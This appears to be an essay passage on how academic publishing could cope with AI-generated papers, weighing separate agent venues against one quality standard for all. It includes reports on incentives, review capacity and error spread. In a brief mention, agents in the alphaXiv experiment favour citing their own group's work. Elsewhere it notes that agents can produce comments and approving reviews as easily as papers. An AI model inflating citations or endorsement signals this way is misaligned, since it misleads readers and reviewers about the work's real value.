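Separate venues work only if operators choose to use them. Suppose an openly AI-generated paper has a 40% chance of acceptance at an agents' conference, where acceptance is worth 100 hours to the operator. Without the label, the same paper has a 5% chance at a journal, where acceptance is worth 2,000 hours. On average, disclosing the AI's role is worth 40 hours and hiding it is worth 100. Agents' venues would then fill up with papers from operators who are honest or have already failed elsewhere, and the second group would lower the venues' reputation, making it more attractive to hide the AI's role. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues hope that their grades would reward disclosure, since a scientist who explains how she directed an agent could earn a B, but this gives an operator who knows his paper deserves an A little reason to disclose.

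A venue can also look busy without having many readers. In the alphaXiv experiment, in which 936 agents each produced a study, TTXVN reports that agents preferred to cite work from their own group. iXBT reports that people had to go through the results separately to find the ones worth attention. Citation counts inside such a community are weak evidence of whether anyone outside it has found the work useful.

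A separate venue also doesn't stop papers from circulating outside it. A student cited one of Rachel So's papers even though it was labelled as an AI's work. A label on the archive's front page doesn't help readers who arrive from a search engine, so the label also has to appear in the paper's title or reference.

Publishing before review also lets errors spread before anyone has checked the work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its public repository of proofs within a day, but hundreds of mathematicians were looking at that repository. An ordinary preprint may go months without a careful reader, while other AI agents can find it and build on it the day it is posted. How much this matters depends on the subject. A wrong claim about plant photographs wastes some computing time, but a wrong drug dose could hurt someone, so the case for publishing before review is weakest for medical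 results.

Reviewing papers after publication doesn't produce more reviewers. *eLife* sent 1,013 papers to review in 2025, hardly more than the alphaXiv agents wrote in twelve weeks. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) reports that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. A post on Springer Nature Communities' *Scientific publication* suggests that journals should stop deciding which papers may exist and instead recommend the ones worth reading, somewhat as YouTube does with videos. Readers need that help, but a recommendation system would have to learn from signals such as comments and approving reviews, which agents can produce as easily as papers.

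### One standard for everyone

Many of these difficulties come from sorting papers by who produced them. A journal could instead hold every paper to the same requirements and reject those that fail. *Rethinking Publication* proposes a single standard of quality for all papers. Similarly, CERN Courier (2026) explains that arXiv's one-year ban punishes unchecked AI output, not the use of AI itself.

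The Agents4Science figures support this approach because they show how hard it would be to separate AI work from human work. Fully automated papers were the most common type but made up less than a quarter of submissions. The rest mixed human and AI work in different proportions at different stages. If a person chose the hypothesis and an agent analysed the data, the paper could belong in either venue. A rule that sent papers to the agents' venue at 50% AI would lead many authors to report a share just below that.

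Separate standards also tend to become lower. Zhang and colleagues say that aiXiv judges papers by a slightly relaxed standard, close to a workshop's, to allow for the state of AI-generated research. But knowing that the plant-disease program is good for AI work doesn't help a farmer who relies on it.

Applying the same standard to human and AI research would improve human papers too. If journals require only AI agents to account for every planned run, a doctoral student can still leave one out without saying so. Requiring this of everyone would catch some of these omissions.

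The same paperwork, however, would be harder for some researchers than for others. An agent can save a complete log with almost no effort, while an ecologist in the field has only a notebook. But she can easily answer questions about her work for years, which an agent's operator may be unable to do. A fair standard would require that a reviewer be able to find out what happened, either from records or by asking the researcher. The plant-disease paper without a log would fail, and so would a paper by a scientist who had lost her notes and couldn't remember what she did.

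A harder objection is that the same review process can let through far more flawed papers from one group than from another. Suppose 10% of human submissions and 50% of unlogged agents' submissions have a serious flaw, and that reviewers reject 30% of the flawed papers and accept all the sound ones. About 7% of the accepted human papers would then be flawed, compared with 41% of the agents'. To get the agents' figure down to 7%, reviewers would have to reject 92% of their flawed papers. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises whenever one group's submissions are much less reliable than another's.

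Defenders of a single standard can accept checking some papers more closely than others, because every paper would still have to meet the same standard. Editors already look harder at papers that resemble paper-mill products. They could do the same for papers from a model version with many retractions or an operator who never keeps logs, and check less when other people have repeatedly confirmed an agent's results. Papers from a human laboratory with a bad record would also get closer checks.

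A journal can apply the same standard to all papers without putting them in the same queue. If a company submits 300 papers in one afternoon, the journal can review a few of them each month so that a doctoral student with one paper doesn't have to wait behind them all. *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* argues that volunteers can never review AI-generated research at scale, and proposes a separate preprint server for it. A journal could take a few papers at a time from such a server, much as *eLife* chooses among preprints, and hold them to its usual standard.
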